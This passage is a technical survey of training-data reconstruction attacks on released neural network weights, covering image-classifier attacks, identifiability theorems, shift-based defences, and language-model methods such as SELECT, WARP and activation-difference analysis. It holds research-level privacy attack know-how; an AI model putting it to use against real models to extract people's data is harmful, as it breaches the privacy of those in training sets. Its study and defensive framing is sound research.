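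The method's main drawback is its memory use, because it has to store a record of the entire simulated run to trace each pixel's effect. On one graphics card, attacking 20 images took about an hour and 4.3 GB of memory, while attacking 120 took more than 15 hours and 22.3 of the card's 24 GB.

### How many weights are enough?

More can be proved about finite networks in the random-feature model, which has a fixed random first layer and is the model Iurada and colleagues attacked. Each image $x$ has a fixed feature vector $\varphi(x)$, which is also the gradient of the output with respect to the $p$ trained weights. Those weights start at zero and the gradients don't change during training, so the final weights are exactly a linear combination of the training images' feature vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i\varphi(x_i)$.

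Iurada and colleagues consider $n$ training examples with $d$ values each, scaled to a common length. Their first theorem applies when an attacker finds $n$ candidates whose feature vectors can be combined to produce the feature vector of every training example. If $p$ is much larger than $dn$, with high probability every candidate is close to some training example. The threshold is $dn$ because the proof has to rule out every false candidate at once, and its error terms shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{dn/p}$, ignoring logarithms.

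Several candidates could still be copies of the same example, leaving others unrecovered. A second theorem rules this out, but only for two training examples. A larger gap between the theory and the attack is that the theorems assume the attacker knows the whole space spanned by the training examples' feature vectors, while the trained weights are only one vector in that space. In experiments, candidates that fully explained this vector also reproduced the whole space once $p$ passed about $dn$, but nobody has proved that this must happen.

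Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering a full dataset from far fewer than $dn$ weights is impossible, because at a fixed numerical precision the weights can't hold that much information. A few unusual examples might still be recoverable.

ReLU units cause a further problem, because some reconstructions come out as photographic negatives. A ReLU can be written as

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|.$$

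ReLU can be written as $(z + |z|)/2$. The $|z|$ term is the same for an image and its negative, so only the linear term distinguishes them, and linear terms from different images can replace one another. Iurada and colleagues' theorems exclude ReLU for this reason, and their error measure for ReLU models treats an image and its negative as the same. Adding a different activation function to the ReLU eliminated negatives from the reconstructions.

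The same attack works on ordinary networks when the attacker knows the final weights of every layer and the starting weights of the last one. But the last layer alone needs about $dn$ weights. To recover 100 CIFAR-10 images from a two-layer network with ten outputs, Iurada and colleagues gave the last layer $4dn$ weights, or about 1.2 million, which requires roughly 123,000 hidden units. The attack is also harder to use on fine-tuned networks, because the last layer is the one a developer is most likely to replace.

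### A guarantee for finite widths

Tansley and colleagues closed part of the gap between the theorems and the attack by proving that, for a wide enough random-feature model, any exact minimiser of the reconstruction loss approximates every training example. The attacker needs only the trained weights, the random first layer and the number of examples, and doesn't need to know the space spanned by the examples' features.

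The theorem assumes a smooth, bounded activation function, which again excludes ReLU. The training examples must be at least a distance $s$ apart, and each coefficient $\alpha_i$ must have an absolute value of at least $c > 0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every training example then has a reconstruction within distance $s$, provided that the width $p$ exceeds a bound proportional to

$$d\left(\frac{\|\alpha\|_1+\|\hat\alpha\|_1}{c}\right)^4,$$

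with further logarithmic factors. Here $\|\alpha\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the constant of proportionality depends on $s$. The argument is a finite version of the one for infinite width. With enough units, the model's kernel is close to its infinite-width limit everywhere on the sphere, so an unmatched training example would still leave a detectable difference.

The guarantee requires far more units than the experiments suggest are necessary. Since each of the $n$ coefficients is at least $c$ in size, the bound grows at least as fast as $dn^4$. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full formula requires more than 80 trillion units, whereas Iurada and colleagues saw the reconstruction error fall at around 307,200. The theorem also assumes that the search finds an exact minimum, which gradient descent may not do.

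### Finding the subspace that contains the data

Tansley and colleagues also show how the first layer can make the search easier. In a fully connected network trained without weight decay, the total change in the first layer's weights, $\Delta W_1$, has one row per unit, and each row is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, so do the rows.

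A singular value decomposition of $\Delta W_1$ orders its main directions by singular value. A sharp drop in these values after the $r$th shows that the subspace has dimension $r$, and the first $r$ directions give its position. The attacker can then search only inside this subspace, using the last layer's weights to test candidates. For random-feature models, the finite-width guarantee holds with $r$ in place of $d$ if the attacker already knows the subspace.

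Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial points that had 60 coordinates but lay in a 30-dimensional subspace. The change in the first layer's weights revealed the subspace, and searching inside it worked as well as if the subspace had been known in advance. This search needed a network about half as wide as a search over all 60 coordinates did.

This helps even when the photographs have no special structure. A set of 100 images always lies in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, so each image can be described by 100 numbers instead of 3,072. The search then has 10,000 unknowns for the images instead of 307,200. The reduction disappears when there are more images than pixel values in each image, unless the images lie in a smaller subspace. It also depends on a fully connected first layer, because a convolutional filter responds to small patches, and knowing the span of those patches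 does little to constrain whole images.

On CIFAR-10, the subspace search outperformed the full search on networks with two, three and five layers. Using the weights of every layer helped at moderate widths, but in very wide networks, using only the last layer's weights gave better reconstructions and took much less time.

### The sizes tested so far

The table covers the main image experiments. "Starting weights" means the ones the attacker has to know.

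| Method | Network | Starting weights | Training images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loo and colleagues | Fully connected, up to 4,096 units per layer | All | 20 to 500 | More images recovered at greater widths |
| Loo and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | All | 50 to 200 | Some images, limited quality |
| Tian and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | All | 20 to 120 | About 80 of 120 recognisable |
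| Iurada and colleagues | Random features | Zero | 100 | All recovered |
| Iurada and colleagues | Very wide two-layer network | Last layer | 100 | All recovered |
| Iurada and colleagues | ResNet without batch normalisation | Last layer | 10 | Recovered above the threshold |
| Tansley and colleagues | Fully connected, 2 to 5 layers | First and last layers | 10 to 100 | Error falls with width |

Most of these images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Loo and colleagues also trained networks on up to 900 CIFAR-10 images, but deliberately made the networks too narrow for full recovery. Their attack can save memory by updating a few candidate images at a time. SimuDy, the strongest of these methods on a standard deep network, has to hold the whole simulated training run in memory, so it needs more memory for longer runs or larger datasets.

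## When do the weights determine the data, and when do they not?

Attacks on weights look for examples that satisfy the stationarity equation. The examples they find are certain to be the training examples only if the weights are consistent with just one training set, a property called identifiability. Linear networks lack this property. In the earlier worked example, two different datasets gave the same weights. For ReLU networks, Haim and colleagues wrote that they could not fully explain why their search found real training images, because nothing guarantees a unique solution.

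Two later results seem to conflict. *No Prior, No Leakage* (September 2025) proves that two-layer ReLU networks often have false training sets that satisfy the equation, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. In February 2026, Shen and colleagues proved that the weights of certain other two-layer networks determine every example on the margin.

### Merging and splitting examples

A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show how false training sets arise. Let the unit have incoming weights $w = (1,0)$ and outgoing weight $v = 1$, and let the training points be $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, both labelled $+1$. While the unit is on, stationarity requires

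$$w = v\sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad v = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

Multipliers of 0.5 satisfy both equations, but so do many other sets of points.

| Candidate set | Multipliers | Weighted sum | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the training set | 0.5, 0.5 | $(1,0)$ | 1, 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| $(1,3)$ and $(1,-1)$ | 0.25, 0.75 | $(1,0)$ | 1, 1 |
| $(1,1000)$ and $(1,-1000)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $(1,0)$ | 1, 1 |
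| $(1.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $(1,0)$ | 1.5, 0.5 |

The second row is an example of the merge lemma in *No Prior, No Leakage*. Suppose two examples have the same label, switch on the same units and have positive multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Then the single point

$$\frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2},$$

with multiplier $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, can take their place.

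The split lemma does the reverse, replacing a point $x$ with $x+\alpha\nu$ and $x-\beta\nu$, where $\nu$ is any direction and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive distances. The new multipliers are $\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\lambda$ and $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\lambda$ respectively, so the point that moves further gets the smaller multiplier. Both new points must activate the same units as $x$ and stay in the same class. Splitting $(1,0)$ along $\nu = (0,1)$ with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the third row.

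Both lemmas work because a ReLU network's gradient has the form $Ax + c$, with $A$ and $c$ fixed, wherever the same units are on, so the weighted average of two gradients there is the gradient at the weighted average of the two points. The false set in the last row of the table satisfies stationarity but has outputs of 1.5 and 0.5, so it breaks the margin conditions. The original attack leaves those conditions out, so it can't detect this. The other false sets satisfy all the KKT conditions.

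### How far away a false training set can be

At a KKT point, each first-layer unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every example, it is perpendicular to every unit's weights, so moving an input along $u$ doesn't change the network's output. An attacker could therefore replace each training example with two points, shifted any equal distance in opposite directions along $u$ and each given half the original coefficient, and still satisfy the KKT equation for the weights. The new points lie on the margin if the originals did, so an attacker who knew the margin still couldn't rule them out.

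This is the main theorem of *No Prior, No Leakage*, and it applies whenever the training examples do not span the whole input space. The 500 images behind the animal-and-vehicle classifier span at most 500 of 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,572 dimensions for false solutions. The theorem covers two-layer networks, but the argument depends only on the first layer's weights, so it also works for this three-layer classifier if the classifier's weights satisfy the equation exactly.

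A second theorem covers examples that almost miss a direction. Let $\nu$ have length 1, let no example extend further than $\gamma$ along it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mismatch left in the stationarity equation after training. Splitting an example $x$ along $\nu$ leaves the mismatch no larger than $\varepsilon$ if the new points keep the same class and each moves at most

$$\min_j \frac{|w_j\cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\,|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

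The numerator is the size of unit $j$'s total input, which measures how close the unit is to switching on or off. In a network with many units, at least one is usually close to switching, so this guarantee covers only short splits. That may explain why Haim and colleagues recovered all 20 points on a circle without a prior. Those points span the plane, so the first theorem doesn't apply, and the 1,000 units in each layer divide the plane into small regions.

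### Activations that reveal more

Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a power $q$ instead of applying a ReLU:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot x)^q.$$

With $q = 1$, the network is linear and reveals only one weighted sum of the examples. With $q = 2$, the equations depend on the data only through the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, x_i x_i^\top$, which many datasets share. For example, if all labels and multipliers are 1, the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives the same matrix as the pair $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

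Powers of three or more are different. Define the function

$$f(w) = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot w)^{q-1}x_i.$$

Stationarity then requires $w_j = q\,a_j f(w_j)$ for every unit. The attacker knows $w_j$ and $a_j$, so each unit gives the value of $f$ at one point. Each entry of $f$ is a polynomial with

$$N = \binom{d+q-2}{q-1}$$

coefficients, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If the units' weights are varied enough to supply $N$ independent values, they determine $f$ completely. The function $f$ in turn determines the sum $\sum_i\lambda_i y_i (x_i\cdot w)^q$ for every $w$. That sum can be broken down into individual examples in only one way, provided the examples have length 1 and are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The two pairs that a quadratic network confuses are easy to tell apart with cubes. At $w = (1,0)$ the sum is 1 for the first pair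 and $0.216 - 0.512 = -0.296$ for the second.

For $q = 3$, $N$ is $d(d+1)/2$. This gives the minimum width the theorem requires.

| Inputs | Units needed for $q = 3$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 307,720 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | 4,720,128 |

A cubic network for MNIST digits would therefore need about 242 million weights. This width is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Shen and colleagues conjecture that narrower networks can still reveal some examples approximately. They also extend the theorem to activations that mix several powers. Cai and colleagues' result on nearly homogeneous networks implies that only the highest power matters in the limit of long training.

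### Why the two results are compatible

Merging and splitting usually fail in a cubic network because the gradient is not linear in the input. For a unit with a single input and weight 1, the gradient for that weight is proportional to $x^3$. Splitting $x = 1$ into 1.5 and 0.5 raises the average of $x^3$ from 1 to $(3.375 + 0.125)/2 = 1.75$, so the equation no longer holds. In a ReLU network the same gradient is proportional to $x$, and the average is still 1.

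Curvature doesn't prevent splits along an unused direction, though. If $u$ is perpendicular to every unit's weights, moving an example along $u$ changes no unit's input. The width condition in Shen and colleagues' theorem rules out this case. Their equation places every unit's weights in the span of the margin examples. If those examples don't span the whole input space, neither do the weights, and no number of units can supply $N$ independent values. The condition therefore requires margin examples that span the whole input space, which is the case that the main theorem of *No Prior, No Leakage* leaves out.

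The condition is very restrictive in practice. Linearly independent examples span 784 dimensions only if there are exactly 784 of them, so a network trained on 500 digits cannot meet the condition at any width. Adding digits wouldn't help, because MNIST images are always black in the corners and therefore cannot span all 784 dimensions. An attacker who assumes that the examples lie in the space spanned by the units' weights could probably apply the same argument inside that space. For 500 independent margin examples, the argument would require 125,250 cubic units.

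Neither theorem settles the practical case of a ReLU network trained on photographs when the attacker knows the range of pixel values. Tansley and colleagues proved a finite-width guarantee for random-feature models, but it also excludes ReLU.

### What the pixel range rules out

Restricting pixels to a valid range limits how far a split can move an image, so it rules out the most distant false sets. It still allows merges, because the average of two valid photographs also has valid pixel values. It also allows small splits, which add a faint pattern of static to one copy of an image and subtract it from the other. Both copies would look like noisy versions of the real photograph. Such splits may contribute to the noise in the reconstructions of Haim and colleagues, who suggested either a difficult search or incomplete training as the cause.

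*No Prior, No Leakage* tests the attack without this knowledge. The researchers placed 500 points at random on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of their first coordinate. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on these points for 500,000 passes, until its loss was $10^{-7}$. They ran the attack several times, starting the candidates on spheres of different radii. Every run ended with an objective between 330 and 332, but the average distance from the five best reconstructions to the training set grew as the starting radius moved away from the true radius.

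The experiment shows that an attacker can't use the objective to choose the right starting scale. It is weaker evidence that the search ends at the false training sets in the theorem, because if the network were at an exact KKT point, those sets would bring the objective to zero. A value of 330 means either that the search stalled or that the network was far from a KKT point. It is hard to tell how much of the weights the candidates explained without knowing the length of the weight vector, which alone would determine the objective if every multiplier were zero.

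Most attackers would have the missing prior. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows the range of pixel values. The scale of other data, such as laboratory measurements, may be less obvious, but developers often rescale their inputs to a standard range before training.

### Hiding the data with a secret shift

The same paper proposes a defence: the owner adds a secret constant to all the training data so that the attacker searches in the wrong place. The researchers tested it by adding 0.5 or 5 to every pixel value in CIFAR images and running the attack without a penalty on pixel range. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions had vague features of a few training images, and many looked like blends, as we would expect from the merge lemma. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

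However, instead of training a network on shifted images, they took the network that Haim and colleagues had trained on ordinary images and edited its first-layer biases, so that it gave a shifted image the same output as it had given the original. They describe this as conceptually equivalent to retraining, but the stationarity equation is not the same. For one unit and one training example, $x = 2$, the unit's weight at a KKT point is $w = 2c$ and its bias is $b = c$ for some number $c$, so $w/b = 2$. If the example is shifted by 5, a unit trained on $x = 7$ would have $w/b = 7$. Editing the bias instead changes it to $b - 5w = -9c$, which gives a ratio of about $-0.22$. The shifted example doesn't satisfy the edited network's equation, so the attack might have failed even with a perfect prior.

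The example also suggests a weakness in the defence. For any first-layer unit with a nonzero bias, the KKT conditions give

$$\frac{w_j}{b_j} = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_i c_{ij}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the coefficient of example $i$ in that unit's weights. Adding $u$ to every example adds exactly $u$ to this ratio. An attacker who displayed the ratios as pictures could look for an offset common to all the units. Real networks satisfy the conditions only approximately, so this estimate would be noisy.

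An owner could hide the offset by training on shifted data and then editing the biases so that the network accepts ordinary inputs. The attacker would then have to guess the shift. A constant shift is a single number and easy to search for, but a different secret shift for each pixel would be much harder. *No Prior, No Leakage* acknowledges that its defences lack a proof and that an attacker might learn the range of the data from the model itself. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024, later revised) makes the same criticism.

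### Does longer training help the attacker?

Haim and colleagues reported that longer training improves reconstruction, as their theory predicts, but *No Prior, No Leakage* concludes that better-trained networks are less vulnerable. It bases this on the limit on splitting distance given earlier. If the data leave a direction completely unused, $\gamma$ is zero and the limit becomes $|w_j\cdot x+b_j|/\varepsilon$ for the most restrictive unit. As training reduces the mismatch $\varepsilon$, this distance can grow without bound.

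The formula measures how much room there is for false solutions, not how often a search ends at one. With a smaller mismatch, the true examples also fit the equation better, which should help the attacker. For images, the pixel range limits the room for false solutions no matter how long training lasts.

The two experiments in *No Prior, No Leakage* don't test the claim, because neither compares different lengths of training. The most direct evidence is that Haim and colleagues got similar results after 10,000 steps and after a million. Longer training therefore seems to make little difference once a network fits its data well, at least for an attacker who knows the pixel range. The network's owner has no good reason to rely on longer training as protection.

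### Splitting candidates to improve the search

Sample splitting, the method that Shen and colleagues use to free stuck candidates, performs the same operation as the split lemma. Let $r$ be the remaining mismatch, with one entry $r_p$ per weight, and let $f_p(x_i)$ be candidate $i$'s contribution to weight $p$ before scaling by its multiplier. The method computes the matrix

$$S(x_i) = -2\lambda_i\sum_p r_p\,\nabla_x^2 f_p(x_i),$$

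which measures how the loss would change if two copies of the candidate moved apart. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue $-s$, the method moves the copies a small distance $\eta$ in opposite directions along the corresponding eigenvector and gives each half the multiplier. The loss falls by about $\tfrac12\eta^2 s$.

With an exact ReLU gradient, the second derivatives are zero wherever the same units stay on, so the matrix is zero and splitting leaves the loss unchanged, as the split lemma requires. Sample splitting can help in practice because the attack replaces the ReLU's derivative with a smooth curve.

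Shen and colleagues added the method to the attack of Loo and colleagues and tested it on networks trained on 100 images. They selected 25 images that passed a quality threshold either with or without splitting. Splitting improved 21 of the 25 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Across the whole CIFAR-10 training set, the gains were mostly among images that the attack already reconstructed fairly well, while poor reconstructions changed little. Each splitting step added only about two minutes for 1,000 candidates.

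They also tracked the original attack on a network trained on 500 images. Without splitting, the loss kept falling, but the candidates first moved closer to the training images and then drifted away. Splitting brought them closer again. An attacker without the originals would see only the falling loss and couldn't tell that the images were getting worse. The method's convergence proof guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat and has no strong downward curvature, which doesn't ensure that the candidates are close to the training images.

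### Convincing images that are not training images

In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) tested how much the starting images influence the result. Their own method looks for images such that training on them would produce the observed weights. They applied it to a linear classifier with a bias and to a network with one hidden layer of 6,144 ReLU units, both trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the squared distance between the real weights and those obtained from the reconstructed images.

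| Starting images | Result | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| The true training images | Training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | Those same other images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

For both models, noise reproduced the weights more closely than the real training images did, so a close match to the weights was not evidence that the images came from the training set.

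Buzaglo and colleagues' attack had a similar weakness. When Runkel and colleagues started it from CIFAR-10 images outside the training set, most results resembled the starting images, although one training image appeared. When they started from noise without tuning its scale, at most three results looked like natural images. Tian and colleagues had more success starting from photographs, but their attack also used the network's initial weights.

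With the scale tuned, the attack produced many recognisable images from noise. Runkel and colleagues picked out five that looked about equally realistic. Four ranked among the ten reconstructions closest to a training image. The fifth ranked 51st and did not resemble its nearest training image. Someone without the training set could not have known which of the five was false.

They argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. Proving that a particular photograph was in the training set would be harder, but the people whose data the attack recovers get limited protection, because an attacker who believes that four out of five images are genuine may act on all of them.

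### What an attacker can be sure of

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that an attacker can sometimes list a finite set of candidates of which at least a quarter are training examples, however many examples or units there are. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks whose input is a single number. The attacker must know the margin, the weights must be both a KKT point and a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, and at least one unit must be on for every training example. The theorem does not show which candidates are genuine.

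The output of such a network is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where each kink is the point at which one unit switches on or off. Among any three consecutive kinks, two belong to units that switch on in the same direction. If no training example lay between those two kinks, both units would respond to exactly the same examples, and the KKT conditions would force the kinks to coincide. A training example on the margin must therefore lie between them. Unless one of the pieces is flat at the margin's height, the output reaches that height, positive or negative, at no more than four points across two neighbouring pieces, and at least one of those points is a training example. A separate argument using the local optimum covers flat pieces.

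Knowing the margin is so useful here because each sloping piece crosses it only at isolated points. With 3,072 inputs, the points on the margin typically form a 3,071-dimensional surface, which leaves far more room for false candidates.

For high-dimensional data, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a result about membership inference instead. If the training examples are nearly perpendicular, then with high probability they all lie exactly on the margin, while a fresh example from the same source has a much smaller output. To tell them apart, an attacker needs only to query the model and compare the size of its output with the margin. For 20 training examples, the theory suggests about 400 dimensions are needed. In experiments with 10,000 hidden units, nearly all fresh examples fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20 dimensions.

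This test cannot confirm that a reconstruction is genuine. Twenty examples in 100 dimensions leave at least 80 directions unused, and at an exact KKT point an attacker can move a training example any distance along those directions without changing the network's output on it. The test would accept all of these false examples.

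## What can be learned about training data from language model weights?

The attacks on image classifiers adjust pixel values in small steps, following a gradient. Text can't change gradually. A language model receives a passage as a list of tokens, looks up each token's embedding (a list of numbers) in a table, and then computes with the embeddings. A gradient can show how an embedding should change, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token, and the nearest real token may fit worse than the original. Trying every passage is also hopeless, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{301}$ passages of 64 tokens.

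Researchers have got around the obstacle in special cases. Tian and colleagues recovered some short sentences from TinyBERT by simulating its training run, and *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) recovers tokens from the gradients that devices exchange in federated learning. Neither approach suits a large model fine-tuned on thousands of passages when only the base and final weights are public.

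The largest language models have ample capacity to store their fine-tuning data. Morris and colleagues point out that these models take up about 2 terabytes, while the data often take up less than a gigabyte.

### Choosing public text that explains the weight change

Morris and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by choosing from text that already exists. Their method, SELECT, starts with a pool of public passages and the weights of the base model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned model, $\theta_f$. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, it first labels every passage in the pool. SELECT then computes each passage's gradient and scores the passage by how far a training step on it would move the base weights towards the fine-tuned ones:

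$$s(x) = -\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0).$$

(Morris and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but gradient descent moves against the gradient.)

SELECT builds its set one passage at a time, aiming for a summed gradient that points from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights. Taking the passages with the highest scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose the weights changed in the direction $(1,1)$, and three passages would move them by $(3,1)$, $(3,0.9)$ and $(0.5,2.5)$. Their scores are 4, 3.9 and 3. The two highest-scoring passages add up to $(6,1.9)$, which points well away from $(1,1)$, while the first and third add up to $(3.5,3.5)$, which points in exactly that direction.

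The published objective is a plain sum of scores, so choosing passages one at a time would give the same result as ranking them. But the two methods perform very differently in the experiments, so the code presumably compares directions, as in this example.

A passage's gradient at the base weights may poorly predict its effect later in training. SELECT therefore also computes gradients at points along the straight line between the two models' weights, using these points as stand-ins for the missing checkpoints. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

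### Substitutes for the training data

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. AG News has four news topics, DBPedia has 14 categories of factual article, and IMDB has positive and negative film reviews. The researchers used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table compares the results with those from training on 1,000 random passages from the same pool and on the true data.

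| Dataset | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, SELECT | Accuracy, true data | Distance to true data, random | Distance to true data, SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| DBPedia | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| IMDB | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 1.16 | 1.13 |

SELECT closes about 64% of the gap between random passages and the true data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia, and 33% on IMDB, where guessing would already give 50% accuracy. The fine-tuned model also labeled the random passages, so the gains come from the selection, not the labels. A real attacker might do slightly worse, because the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop training.

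The last two columns measure how far the sentence embeddings of one collection would have to move to match those of the other. SELECT barely reduces this distance. In a separate test, replacing all 1,000 selected passages with true training examples reduced it to 0.685. The distance also predicts accuracy poorly. On AG News, choosing the most predictable passages gave a distance of 1.06, slightly smaller than SELECT's, but an accuracy of only 63.0%, worse than choosing at random. SELECT found Wikipedia passages useful for training a model to classify news stories, but it did not recover the news stories themselves.

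The results for text generation are similar. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. With 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 after training on random passages, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. With 1 billion weights, the figures were 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15, but choosing the most predictable passages gave 2.63, so using gradients made almost no difference. The distance to the true data was about 1.33 for every method. Morris and colleagues conclude that the pool already resembled the fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with a distance larger than any in the table. They also contradict themselves about which collection was the pool and which was the fine-tuning set.

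The pool of text that SELECT chooses from limits how well it can do. Among the pools tested for AG News, Wikipedia passages gave 79.2% accuracy, while short film reviews gave 36.3%. Knowing the optimiser matters less. SELECT beat random selection for every tested combination of three optimisers, including Adam, which doesn't move the weights by a simple sum of gradients.

If the true fine-tuning data are in the pool, SELECT can help find them. When Morris and colleagues raised the share of true examples in the pool from about 10% to 90%, both accuracy and distance improved. SELECT is therefore a threat to an owner who fine-tuned on public text and wants to hide which text, but it cannot recover private documents that the attacker has never seen.

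### Estimating the mixture of training data

An attacker may only want to know how much of each kind of data, or domain, went into a model. Huang and colleagues designed WARP for this task. The attacker must know the possible domains and have some labelled examples of each from the same source as the training data. In the experiments, each domain was one class of a single dataset, such as a news topic in AG News, and the attacker had 2,500 examples in total.

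Like SELECT, WARP interpolates between the base and fine-tuned weights, in this case at 15 points. At each point $\tilde\theta_t$, it measures how strongly a training step on example $x_i$ would pull the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla\ell(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t)}{\|\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t\|}.$$

WARP rescales the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each domain, producing a table with one row per domain and one column per point. A domain that made up much of the fine-tuning data should have high scores. The simple version of WARP averages each row and converts the averages into shares with a fixed formula. The trained version uses a small neural network, which learns the conversion from other models the attacker has fine-tuned on known mixtures.

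Huang and colleagues tested WARP on 40 random mixtures from each of four datasets. The table gives the average error in a domain's estimated share, using the best interpolation method for each version.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, totalled by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

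An error of 0.046 means the estimate for each domain is off by 4.6 percentage points on average. On BERT, the simple version did worse than membership inference, and the trained version beat membership inference on only two of the four datasets. On GPT-2 Small, even the trained version's error was only about a third lower than the error from guessing equal shares.

Interpolated weights worked better than real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The real checkpoints gave errors of 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2 Small. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisier. The attack still worked when they trained GPT-2 Small for twice as long on AG News.

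The trained version uses a small network that was trained on 32 models fine-tuned on the same source, and with the same procedure, as the models under attack. An outsider examining a commercial model would have to guess both the source and the procedure. Commercial models also go through several stages of training on many overlapping sources, a case that Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

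Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tried to identify only the domain of a hidden dataset, but gave the attacker no examples from it. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the base weights unchanged. Rane trained 36 adapters for one small language model on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and fiction. A classifier then predicted the domain of adapters trained on a dataset it had not seen. It was right 42% of the time using the weights, 61% using the model's internal activity and 64% using the model's written answers, compared with 20% for guessing. With so few datasets, the margin of error for the weights result includes the 20% expected from guessing.

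The weights determine the model's answers, so they contain at least as much information as the answers do. Rane's summary of the weights kept the size of the changes but discarded their direction, which SELECT and WARP use. The classifier could still identify the exact dataset from this summary every time if it had already seen another adapter trained on that dataset, even when the two adapters had mostly different examples. This suggests that the classifier detects the general character of a dataset rather than particular texts.

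Property inference targets a confidential fact about a whole dataset, such as the make-up of a group of patients. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) tests two such attacks on fine-tuned language models. In the shadow-model attack, the attacker trains models on data where the property is known, then learns how word frequencies vary with it. In the simpler generation attack, the attacker generates many texts with the target model and counts how often the property appears. The generation attack was highly effective on models fine-tuned for chat completion. The shadow-model attack did particularly well on question-answering models when the questions revealed more about the property than the answers did.

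An owner can try to disguise the property after training. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) train the finished model further so that its outputs show a chosen ratio instead of the true one. This needs neither the original data nor retraining from scratch. The defence changes what the model writes, so an owner who releases the weights would also want to test it against attacks such as WARP.

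### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

A third group of methods aims to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data without a pool of candidate texts or a list of domains. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of random web text. It records each model's activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample and averages the difference between the two models. It then finds the tokens that this average difference most resembles. It also adds a magnified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while that model is writing. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answers a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a cake-baking method.

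To measure how much the activity differences help, they asked GPT-5 to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the fine-tuned models with the activity differences and five queries to each pair of models, and for 39% with 50 queries but without the activity differences. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% with the differences and 1% without them.

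The method can reveal how fine-tuning changed a model without revealing what the training data contained. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers, the effect that Tang and colleagues studied. GPT-5 correctly reported this preference, but the training set contained nothing about cats.

The 33 models are also unusually easy targets. Each was trained on a narrow set of examples with a common theme, and Minder and colleagues argue that the models overfit to that theme. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of web texts and fine-tuning examples, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

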